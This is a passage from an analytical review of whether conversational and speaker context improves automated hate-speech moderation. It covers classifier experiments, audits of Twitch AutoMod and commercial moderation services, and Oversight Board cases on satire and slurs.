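Testing whether the thread helped would require comparing the two cells in the right-hand column, but one is empty. A text-only classifier would probably also have done worse on the context labels. Even a program that perfectly copied the labels made without context would flag 1,472 tweets, when at most 800 of them count as abusive in context. Its F1 would be at most 2 × 800/(1,472 + 800) = 0.70 for abusive tweets and 0.95 for harmless ones, an average of 0.83. A real text-only classifier might score above or below 0.76, so the experiment doesn't show that context hurts. It does show that a score of 0.893 on isolated tweets is weak evidence of how well a classifier judges conversations.

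Including more of the thread didn't help either. The scores with one, two, three or all of the earlier tweets were not significantly different. Some tweets had disappeared from the threads, so a reply could end up next to a message it wasn't answering.

Newer programs have produced similar results. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, trained four multilingual models on 7,388 pairs of English or Danish comments. For each reply, the models had to decide whether it was hateful, whether it was constructive and whether it agreed with the comment it answered. Each model had one version that read only the reply and another that also read the parent:

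| Model | Average F1, reply only | Average F1, with parent | F1 for hateful replies, reply only | F1 for hateful replies, with parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large | 0.816 | 0.820 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.813 | 0.816 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa | 0.806 | 0.786 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| mmBERT | 0.790 | 0.793 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Including the parent comment made three of the four models worse at finding hateful replies. Agreement is a relationship between the two comments, so the parent should help a great deal in detecting it. But including the parent raised the F1 for agreement by only one or two points in three models and lowered it by two in the fourth. These models evidently made poor use of the parent, so their results can't show that hateful replies rarely depend on it.

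Some earlier studies found larger gains. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) lists three in which replies, article titles or usernames raised F1 by between two and six points. One of the three used about 1,500 comments on Fox News articles. Pavlopoulos and colleagues point out that these comments came from only ten articles and that one person had labelled most of them. With so few articles, a classifier given the title can learn which discussions were the most abusive without getting any better at classifying individual replies.

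*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains on 153,144 replies to tweets, but its experiment can't support the critics. Perspective assigned the labels based on each message's text, so the experiment couldn't show whether the parent tweet helps correct a wrong label. Adding the parent's text to the reply's text left BERT's F1 at 0.70 and lowered the F1 of three simpler classifiers. The gains came from combinations of other features. Many of these, such as the reply's length and how negative its words were, described the reply itself, so a content-only classifier could have used them too.

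### Reply networks and user histories

Other researchers have ignored the words and looked at how people behave around a message. Papegnies, Labatut and colleagues (2017), in *Graph-based Features for Automatic Online Abuse Detection*, studied chat messages from SpaceOrigin, a French online game. They compared 779 messages that players had reported and moderators had confirmed as abusive with 2,000 messages chosen at random from the rest.

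For each message, the program built a network of the people who had posted among the 100 messages before it and the 100 after it. It moved a window of ten messages along the conversation, one message at a time. At each step, it strengthened the links between the last speaker in the window and the others in it, on the assumption that the speaker was addressing them, especially those who had posted most recently or whom the speaker had named. The program then calculated properties of the network, such as how many people the message's writer was linked to and how central the writer was.

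This classifier had an F1 of 0.77 with no information about the words. The team's earlier classifier, which relied mainly on the text, scored 0.72 on the same messages. People react to abuse, and a writer who disguises an insult by misspelling it can't control how others respond.

Two thirds of the network's features used messages posted after the one being classified. Those features could help a moderator who reviews a conversation later, but not a program that has to decide whether to publish a message. The network may also have detected commotion that leads players to report someone. Because the harmless messages were a random sample, they would have included few heated arguments without abuse.

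The balance of the test set also makes the classifier look more accurate than it would be in use. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 9% of the harmless messages. The full archive contained just over four million messages, so at that rate the classifier would find about 600 of the confirmed cases but also flag about 366,000 messages not confirmed as abuse. Some of these would be abuse that nobody had reported. The text-based classifier would have raised even more false alarms. Papegnies and colleagues suggest using the network to alert moderators instead of punishing people automatically.

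A writer's history can also provide context. Kurrek and colleagues mention programs that looked for profanity in a person's past comments, converted all their earlier posts into vectors or recorded how often they logged in, with mixed success. History can clarify what a message means, as when the students in the irony experiment discovered that someone praising Ted Cruz had repeatedly criticized him. But if a few people wrote most of the abusive messages in a dataset, history can also raise a program's test score merely by helping it recognize those people. Researchers can prevent this by putting each person's messages entirely in either the training data or the test data.

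Facts about an account may be less useful than what the person has written. In the experiment by Alharthi and colleagues, classifiers that used only account details, such as the number of followers, had F1 scores between 0.17 and 0.34. But those details described the person receiving the reply, so the scores don't measure whether it helps to know who wrote the reply.

### Language models with more information

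A general-purpose language model can receive context as ordinary sentences, without special training. Dorn and colleagues used this to test whether models account for the speaker's identity. They gave five models tweets containing LGBTQ slurs and asked how harmful each tweet was. In some prompts, they also said whether the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and in others they asked the model to reason step by step about this.

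The models still flagged many harmless tweets, and step-by-step reasoning brought only limited improvement. They did worst on tweets whose text suggested that the author belonged to the targeted group, where no model had an F1 above 0.24. When annotators assumed that the author was a member of the group, they judged 15% of the whole dataset harmful. If the same share of these tweets were harmful, a program that flagged them all would do about as well as the models, with an F1 of 2 × 0.15/(1 + 0.15) = 0.26.

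Most of these errors are misreadings, since the clue to the author's identity was in the tweet. They show that a program can receive the relevant fact and fail to use it. The researchers built the dataset from tweets that another classifier had already judged highly toxic, so the low scores don't represent performance on ordinary posts. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

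Newer models can still react to context differently from people. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5 often wrongly treats the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. It labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among news comments that most annotators considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with at least four such words.

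People say "you" more often deep inside a thread, so Haiku's labels made discussions appear to become more toxic as they went on, although the annotators' labels showed no such rise. Among replies, showing Haiku the parent comment increased this distortion from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per step deeper into the thread. The annotators who supplied the comparison labels hadn't seen the parent, so some of the extra flags might have been justified. Still, the sentence about the awesome article is harmless in almost any thread, so correcting that error depends more on interpreting the sentence itself than on adding context.

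Brook and Markov asked a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write a short explanation of each of 21,480 tweets from hate groups' accounts, including the people and events the tweet mentioned and anything it implied. They then gave each tweet and its explanation to a smaller classifier. The classifier's F1, averaged over ten runs, rose from 0.72 to 0.75.

Gemini received only the tweet, so the whole system was still a content-only classifier. The three-point gain came from general knowledge that the smaller classifier lacked, and the mistakes this knowledge corrected were misreadings. A paper can therefore report a benefit from "context" without supplying any of the kind the critics mean.

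The experiment also shows how much performance depends on the way the classifier combines the tweet and the explanation. The best method turned them into separate vectors and placed these side by side. Joining the two texts before turning them into a vector gave an F1 of 0.73. Two more elaborate methods, one of which had Gemini rewrite the tweet to include the explanation, scored 0.71, slightly below the classifier without explanations. The explanations averaged 78 tokens (words or parts of words) and the tweets only 17, so an explanation can easily outweigh the tweet.

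Context helps most clearly when it supplies specific information that a model lacks. In De Kock and colleagues' experiment with extremist vocabulary, providing ten posts that used an unfamiliar word roughly doubled the share of correct definitions.

### Why the average gains are small

The simplest explanation is that few posts in most datasets depend on context. Suppose that 5% of posts do, and that giving a classifier the thread lowers its error rate on them from 50% to 30%. This large improvement raises overall accuracy by only 0.05 × 20 = 1 percentage point. If the longer input also causes one more mistake per hundred on the other 95% of posts, overall accuracy falls by 0.95 points, which cancels nearly all of the gain.

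In the Reddit experiment, adding the forum's name corrected many labels but made nearly as many others wrong, so an average can hide a real benefit. A better test would have several groups of annotators identify the posts whose meaning depends on context, then report results for those posts separately. With only two groups, random disagreement between them could decide which posts are included.

Training labels made without context are another possible cause. A classifier trained on such labels gains nothing from using the thread, and a test based on them will penalize it for doing so. This applies to Perspective and to the experiment by Alharthi and colleagues, but it doesn't explain every failure. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained classifiers on labels made with the parent in view, and these did no better. Menini and colleagues also used labels made with context for both training and testing,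 and their classifier had trouble identifying the abusive tweets even with the full thread.

Some of the remaining failures come from crude methods and weak models. The best evidence is that models judging whether a reply agreed or disagreed with a comment did almost no better when they were shown the comment, which a person would find very useful. A stronger model should benefit from seeing it, but the experiments with language models show that a program can interpret a sentence about the author correctly and still give it too little weight.

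Researchers may also be supplying the wrong context, such as the parent comment when the meaning depends on the forum being about cars, or the forum's name when it depends on two people being friends. None of these experiments compared how much the same classifier improved when given the forum's name, the thread or the writer's history.

The Reddit result suggests that the critics' claim about classifiers matters even if context-dependent posts are rare, because reclaimed slurs are rare in the corpus but matter a great deal to the people who use them. The small gains elsewhere don't refute the critics, since most of the programs were bad at using context, but they do suggest that adding context is not an easy fix. So far, replacing a weak classifier with a stronger one has helped far more than adding context. On the slur corpus, moving from logistic regression to BERT raised accuracy by 8.5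 percentage points, and adding the forum's name raised it by another 0.7.

### Objections to using information about the speaker

A classifier that uses the forum's name classifies a comment partly by what other people post there. In the Reddit experiment, the name helped the classifier find derogatory comments mostly in hostile forums and clear harmless ones mostly in supportive forums. But it can also lead the classifier to wrongly flag someone who defends trans people on a hostile forum. If nine in ten comments with a slur there are derogatory, the classifier will make the fewest mistakes by flagging every unclear comment, and all of its false positives will affect the minority who don't share the forum's hostility. The classifier may also miss abuse from someone who goes to a supportive forum to attack its members, because most comments there are harmless.

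Vectors built from shared users extend this to people's wider associations. One of the forums closest to GenderCritical was GCdebatesQT, whose name suggests that people on both sides post there. Shared users make two forums look similar whether those users agree or argue with each other.

Using the speaker's identity is more intrusive. A website that wants to allow reclaimed slurs has to either ask people whether they belong to the targeted group or guess. Kurrek and colleagues note that programs have guessed gender from usernames, profile descriptions and the characters people choose in games, and that this fails when a name is gender-neutral. People may also lie when asked, as they do about their age to see adult content.

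Profile descriptions are a tempting source of context because people write them voluntarily. The MultiPRIDE competition, which Ferrando and colleagues organized in 2026, asked teams to detect reclaimed slurs from the text alone in one task and from the text and the writer's profile in another. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026), a paper by one of the entrants, explains that teams in the second task could also use other information about the writer. A classifier that uses this information works best for people who are open about their sexuality or gender.

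Suppose that 1,000 posts contain a slur. Members of the targeted group wrote 300 of them, of which 270 are harmless. Outsiders wrote the other 700, of which 100 are harmless. A website that removes every post makes 370 mistakes. If it could identify all the members and allowed only their posts, it would make 130 mistakes, keeping 30 abusive posts from members and removing 100 harmless ones from outsiders. But if only half the members' posts come from people who reveal their identity in their profiles, and those posts are as likely to be abusive as the rest, the website makes 250 mistakes. Only the members who reveal their identity benefit, and the others still lose 135 harmless posts. Outsiders can also falsely claim to be members in their profiles so that they can use the slur abusively.

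Identifying people can endanger them too. Dorn and colleagues warn that publicly labelling someone as trans or non-binary can cause harm, especially if they hide their identity for safety. Such people are easy to find. Dorn and colleagues' own dataset came from tweets by about 3,000 users whom other researchers had identified by searching Twitter profiles for pronouns. Those users had made the information public, but a website that inferred it from private behaviour would create a sensitive record that could leak or that a government could demand.

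Another problem is that a classifier can use histories and threads only if the website keeps them. When Menini and colleagues tried to retrieve an older collection of tweets, only 39% of the abusive ones and 55% of the others were still available. Users had deleted some, and Twitter had suspended some accounts. A classifier that needs the whole conversation will either work with missing messages or depend on copies of messages that people thought they had deleted.

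Context also costs money, since a program has to process more text. In the English and Danish dataset, replies averaged 32 tokens alone and 84 with their parent. A whole thread or a person's history can be many times longer, and human moderators need time to read it. Xenos and colleagues propose consulting the parent only when it is likely to matter. They trained a BERT model to predict, from the reply alone, how much seeing the parent would change the annotators' judgement. The model ranked a comment that looked worse without its parent above another comment about 80% of the time. Short replies such as "NO!!" are an obvious case where a reader needs context.

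Some kinds of context, such as the parent comment and the forum's name, avoid most of these objections. The parent comment is usually visible to everyone who reads the reply, and the forum's name adds only a few tokens. Neither requires the website to work out who the writer is, although posting in a support forum for trans people may itself reveal something about the writer. They can't settle every case, because how to judge some uses of reclaimed slurs depends on the speaker's identity. A website could leave those cases to a moderator from the community, who may already know the writer, instead of profiling everyone who posts.

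## Deployed moderation systems and disputed removals

Companies rarely publish how their moderation programs work. Outsiders can still test a program by sending it messages and recording which ones it blocks. They can also study individual removals, because a few appeals reach a body that publishes the reasons for its decisions.

### Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch is a live video site where viewers talk to the streamer and each other in a text chat. Streamers can turn on AutoMod, which holds back messages it classifies as offensive for a moderator to review. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) set up channels that only their team could see and had bots post more than 107,000 comments from four existing datasets. With all the filters against discrimination set to maximum, AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful comments.

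| Dataset | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Social media posts (SBIC) | 19% | 9% |
| Sentences written to fool classifiers (DynaHate) | 41% | 41% |
| Sentences generated by GPT-3 (ToxiGen) | 7% | 2% |
| Tweets with indirect hate (Implicit Hate Corpus) | 6% | 3% |

On the sentences written to fool classifiers, AutoMod did no better than blocking messages at random.

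The researchers suspected that AutoMod mainly looked for slurs. They took 110 offensive messages that it had let through, none containing a slur, and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. These blocks were correct, but the original messages had expressed much the same contempt in politer words.

Twitch's rules allow some otherwise forbidden words when people clearly use them "in an empowering way". To test this, the researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write harmless messages around them, such as educational ones. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. Because the researchers built the messages around phrases likely to trigger the filter, these figures are a poor guide to ordinary chat. The right-hand column of the table is a better one, although it too comes from datasets,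 not from Twitch.

One test varied the surrounding conversation. AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when the bots sent only those. It blocked the same 35 when the bots mixed in 100 harmless messages, and changing the order made no difference. Shukla and colleagues conclude that AutoMod ignores the conversation. They are probably right, but the added messages weren't replies to the hateful ones, so a person reading the whole chat would have had no reason to judge the hateful messages differently either.

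Most of AutoMod's mistakes look like misreadings of the text. The researchers gave seven language models Twitch's rules and the same kinds of messages, again without any conversation, and the models did better overall. The extra hate they found must therefore have been recognizable from the text alone. The educational messages could also be recognized as harmless from the text, because GPT-4o had written a harmless purpose into them.

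### Five commercial services

Websites that don't build their own classifier can pay for one or use a free service. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five such services in 2024 with about five million queries. The table shows their error rates on two of the four datasets, comments from news websites and the social media posts that the Twitch researchers also used:

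| Service | News: harmless flagged | News: abusive missed | Social media: harmless flagged | Social media: abusive missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% | 26% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Perspective did much better on the news comments, a dataset that its maker, Jigsaw, had published. Google's service flagged nearly all the abusive news comments but also most of the harmless ones. Of 400 computer-generated sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

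One of the published scores appears to be wrong. The paper reports that OpenAI's service missed 33% of the hateful computer-generated sentences. Half of the dataset was hateful, so the service's accuracy of 70.3% and false positive rate of 5.6% imply that it missed about 54%, slightly more than the 52% Amazon's service missed.

To find out why the services flagged harmless text, the researchers replaced a neutral name for a majority group with one for a minority and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Missing context can't explain the increase, because both versions had the same context.

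Two of the researchers also read 928 messages that the services had wrongly flagged, and sorted them by the probable reason. These are the main categories that bear on context:

| Type of message | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or descriptive statement | 36% | 53% | 36% | 27% | 22% |
| Contains a slur | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Opposes hate | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
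| Reclaims a slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Researcher unsure | 10% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 11% |

The researchers chose "unsure" when they needed more context, but also when they couldn't decide whether a message was hateful or why the service had flagged it. Messages they knew to need context therefore made up at most 9% to 17% of the false positives. Some of the messages with slurs may also have depended on who was speaking. Counting all of those and all the reclaimed slurs raises the share to between 22% and 36%. Even on this generous count, about two thirds or more of the false positives came from misreadings or other causes unrelated to context.

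The share could be higher on a real website, because Hartmann and colleagues used only messages on which at least three annotators had agreed. This probably excluded many messages that are ambiguous without their context.

### Perspective's record on slurs

Researchers have tested Perspective more than most other services, partly because it was free. Jigsaw is shutting it down at the end of 2026. Nobody outside the company will then be able to repeat the tests, and the results are mainly of historical interest. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, draw lessons from the closure for researchers who used it as a measuring tool.

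In 2022 Kurrek and colleagues ran their whole Reddit slur corpus through Perspective and counted a score of 0.8 or more as a flag. The table compares it with their own text-only BERT classifier:

| Type of comment | Perspective flagged | Text-only BERT flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 71% | 88% |
| Other non-derogatory | 53% | 10% |
| Reclaimed | 53% | 47% |
| Homonym | 11% | 6% |

The comparison is unfair to Perspective because BERT had trained on this corpus and because Perspective scores rudeness, so some of its flags on non-derogatory comments may have been correct by its own definition. But both programs received only the text, and BERT flagged a much smaller share of the comments that quote, discuss or object to slurs. This shows that most of Perspective's flags on those comments had little to do with missing context. In their earlier test, Kurrek and colleagues found that Perspective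 gave a score of 0.889 to a comment recalling that a stranger had once called the writer two slurs, even though the sentence made clear that the writer was the victim.

BERT barely improved on Perspective for comments with reclaimed slurs. This fits the idea that readers need to know who is speaking, although BERT also had few such comments to learn from.

Kurrek and colleagues also cite *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021), which found that drag queens' Twitter accounts had higher average toxicity scores from Perspective than accounts associated with white nationalists. The paper points to "mock impoliteness", the friendly insults that LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility. A stranger who sees one of these insults out of context may be unable to tell that it is friendly. But the averages also include tweets that Perspective simply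 scored wrongly. They also reflect what the scale measures, since a white nationalist can express racist views politely.

### How to test for missing context

An audit can show missing-context errors only if it includes identical messages whose correct labels differ with context. Private Twitch channels would be a good place to test this. Two bots could tease each other like old friends in one channel before one of them posts an insult, and the same insult could follow a real quarrel in another. People would then judge the insult in each conversation and on its own. If they couldn't classify it from the words alone but agreed that it was friendly in one chat and abusive in the other, a classifier that gave both the same label would have made one missing-context error.

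Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that they sent messages one by one, without dialogue, but suspect that dialogue wouldn't have changed their results. AutoMod might well have made the same decisions, but some that were correct for an isolated message would have been mistakes in a dialogue, and vice versa.

The audit would also need a baseline. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) covers five moderation services and measures how much more often they wrongly block text about a group than other text. An audit of context could likewise subtract the mistakes a program makes on messages whose meaning is clear from the words alone.

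The nearest thing to such an audit so far is the study in which Chance and colleagues had annotators judge each post under two assumptions about its author. They compared both sets of answers with Perspective's "identity attack" score. The table gives the average difference between that score and the share of annotators who would report the post:

| Word | Difference, author a member | Difference, author an outsider | Sum | Lowest possible sum |
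|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-slur | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.61 | at least 0.27 |
| n-slur | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.56 | at least 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.40 | at least 0.15 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-slur were much closer to annotators' judgments when the annotators assumed an outsider had written the posts. It scored none of these posts below 0.40.

The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the annotators' answers. A program that has no information about the author has to give a post the same score whoever wrote it. If 20% of annotators would report a post by a member and 60% would report it from an outsider, a score of 0.6 matches the outsider figure but is 0.4 away from the member figure, while a score of 0.4 is 0.2 away from each. The two differences always add up to at least 0.4. For the n-slur, annotators would report 24% of posts by members and 54% by outsiders,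 so the average total can't be lower than 0.30.

By this measure, more than half of Perspective's total difference for the n-slur was unavoidable without knowing the author. For the other two words, the unavoidable part was at least 38% to 44%. Better reading of the text might reduce the rest, but some of it may exist because an "identity attack" isn't quite the same as something people would report. Each post also had only six to nine annotators. The measure counts the two kinds of author equally, so on a website where nearly everyone is an outsider, a program that fits the outsider answers would do well.

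Some of the largest individual differences have simpler explanations. One post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once used the British word for cigarettes that is also the f-slur. Perspective's score for it was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report it if the author were a member. The word "smoking" should have been enough to identify the intended meaning. Another post paraphrased a song by Noname, which a reader or program could recognize only by knowing the lyrics.

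### Satire before the Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has to follow the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts but not its broader recommendations. The Board's best-known decision on satire is *“Two buttons” meme*, from 2021. A Facebook user in the United States had adapted a popular cartoon of a sweating man who can't decide which of two buttons to press, replacing the man's face with a Turkish flag. The buttons were labelled "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it".

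Two moderators thought the comment broke the rules, but they chose different rules. Facebook rejected the user's appeal, arguing that the sweating figure could be either condemning or embracing the statements.

A majority of the Board ordered Facebook to restore the comment. People normally use this cartoon to expose a contradiction, and the majority knew the Turkish government denied the genocide. They also pointed to the flag and a "thinking face" emoji, which people often use sarcastically. A minority thought the user's intention remained unclear and that satirists should make their target explicit.

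The moderators lacked background knowledge, and perhaps time, more than information about this comment. They could see the flag, the emoji and the format, and the post the user was answering, about a woman's veil, would hardly have helped. But a program that received only the words on the buttons would have lacked the context the flag provided. The Board members disagreed even after studying the case at length, so more information wouldn't necessarily have produced agreement.

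The dispute was partly about the rules. Meta's *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian genocide* (2023) states that the company doesn't allow hate speech "even in the context of satire". Yet Facebook had a narrow exception for satire at the time but hadn't included it in its published rules.

The Oversight Board recommended that moderators have time to investigate satire and access to staff with local knowledge, and that users be able to explain themselves when they appeal. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025), users have been able to add such explanations since August 2023 on Facebook and November 2023 on Instagram. The two platforms received more than 7.3 million appeals in February 2024. If reviewers spent five minutes on each, they would need about 608,000 hours, or a month's work from roughly 3,800 full-time staff. Meta reported carrying out the recommendation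 on satire procedures only in part, according to a later Board decision.

Meta has continued to remove satire by mistake:

- In the Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024), Meta had removed a satirical post in the form of a fake thread. It reversed the decision after the Board raised the case.
- In another Oversight Board case, Meta removed a cartoon about the Taliban's oppression of Afghan women under its rules on dangerous organizations, and later acknowledged the error.
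- The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) concerned a parody of the *Dumb and Dumber* film poster with Kamala Harris and Tim Walz. TheWrap's *Facebook Oversight Board Unblocks Harris-Walz ‘Dumb and Dumber’ Meme as Political Satire* reports that Meta removed it because the two candidates were pinching each other's nipples through their clothes, as in the original poster.

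In the first two cases, a second look was apparently enough for Meta to reverse its decision. In the third, the reviewer needed to recognize a film poster. None of the cases clearly depended on who posted the satire or what came before it. The last two also involved pictures, so they are weak evidence about programs that read text.

In a similar case that the Oversight Board decided in 2022, an Instagram account for queer Arab culture had posted pictures of Arabic insults for effeminate men, with a caption saying that it wanted to reclaim them. Meta removed the post, restored it and removed it again after another report. It finally restored the post after a further internal review, before the Board selected the case. The caption explained the writer's purpose, so the moderators who removed the post didn't need to guess it.

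The best example of missing context is a case where Meta left abuse up. In February 2026 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to keep two pieces of content that, according to CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit working against online antisemitism, used monkey emojis to abuse Black people. A comment that is only a monkey emoji could be about a monkey, so a reviewer has to see whom it is aimed at. The Board asked Meta to add examples with emojis to the training data for its automated systems. These examples would teach a program that the emoji can be racist, but the program would still need the photo or post the emoji responds to.

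### Names and words with two meanings

In January 2021 Facebook apologized for removing posts that mentioned Plymouth Hoe, a stretch of seafront in the English city of Plymouth. It restored the posts after people complained. "Hoe" is an old word for a ridge, but in modern slang it is also an insult for women. The word "Plymouth" right before it was enough to show which meaning was intended, so the moderation system didn't need information about the writer or the conversation. A message such as "see you at the hoe later" could be ambiguous to a reader who didn't know it came from a Plymouth residents' group.

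A case from Myanmar is harder to classify. Facebook removed a post after translating part of it as a swear word followed by "Chinese". According to The Verge Today's *Facebook oversight board myanmar china hate speech ruling decision*, the same Burmese word can mean a state or people from that state. The user described the post as advice to elected leaders and asked for a reviewer who understood the language. The Oversight Board concluded that the user was criticizing the Chinese state. If the advice was as clear as the user suggested, the original reviewer mainly needed a better understanding of Burmese.

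### The Rabat test

International human rights law offers a more systematic way to use context. The United Nations' Rabat Plan of Action, which experts adopted in Morocco in 2012, sets out six factors for deciding when incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence is serious enough to be a crime:

1. **Context:** the social and political situation at the time.
2. **Speaker:** the person's position and influence over the audience.
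3. **Intent:** whether they meant to incite people. Carelessness isn't enough.
4. **Content and form:** what they said, how directly and in what style.
5. **Reach:** how public the statement was and how many people it could influence.
6. **Likelihood of harm:** how probable and how imminent it was that somebody would act on it.

The Oversight Board listed the plan among the standards that informed its "Two Buttons" decision. The case for removing the cartoon looks weak under the plan's six factors. An ordinary user had posted it in English as a comment on a page about religion, in a format people use for jokes. The majority found that the cartoon didn't increase the risk of violence or discrimination against Armenians.

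Only the fourth factor is mainly about the text, so a content-only classifier can't carry out the test. But the test considers danger as well as meaning. A call to drive a minority out of town means the same thing whether a president or a teenager with twelve followers posts it, though it is far more dangerous from the president. A website could ban both posts without knowing who wrote them. The plan was also written for criminal law, which should require more than a website needs to delete a comment.

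### Language models and human reviewers

According to AEI's *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Congress in 2021 that AI took down more than 95% of the hate speech the company removed. In January 2025 Meta announced that it had begun asking large language models for a second opinion on some posts before acting on them. It also said its automated systems would now concentrate on illegal content and other serious violations, and that it would wait for someone to report less serious ones.

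A second opinion should prevent many misreadings, such as the removal of posts about Plymouth Hoe. It helps less with errors caused by missing context if both programs receive only the post. A language model can also process the thread and the user's explanation, but Meta didn't say in its announcement whether its models receive them.

Hartmann and colleagues describe three ways for a website to use a classifier's score. Human moderators can make every decision with the score as a guide, the program can act automatically above some threshold, or it can decide the clear cases and leave the borderline ones to people. The last method leaves moderators the most time for difficult posts, but it depends on the scores separating those posts from the clear cases. Perspective gave a score of 0.953 to the comment that told somebody the t-slur was a slur. A website that removed everything above 0.9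 and sent scores between 0.6 and 0.9 to moderators would have deleted that comment without anyone looking at the thread. Abuse written in innocent-looking code would score too low to be reviewed.

Human reviewers can miss context too. Two people reviewed the "Two Buttons" cartoon, and both decided against it. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that moderators may trust a program's score too much. According to CyberWell's statement on the emoji case, the Oversight Board called for improvements to both automated and human moderation.

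### Why cases cannot give an error rate

These cases show that particular mistakes happened, but not how common such mistakes are. The Board selects its cases from the appeals it receives, so they exclude people who never appeal. Abuse that a website leaves up becomes a case only if somebody reports it and pursues the complaint. Zuckerberg's 95% doesn't show how common mistakes are either, because it is a share of what Facebook removed and includes any mistaken removals.

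A platform could estimate its rate of wrongful removals by randomly sampling removed posts and having informed reviewers judge each one twice, first alone and then with its thread. Missed abuse is harder to measure because it is rare among the posts that stay up. If one in 2,000 of those posts is abusive, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about five. The platform would have to oversample suspicious posts and then correct its estimate for the oversampling.

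Outsiders can't compare the accuracy of Meta's moderation across languages and regions because they don't have the removed posts. In a 2026 decision, the Oversight Board was still urging Meta to carry out a recommendation that would let Meta make this comparison. As of May 2026, 73 of the Board's recommendations were still in progress.
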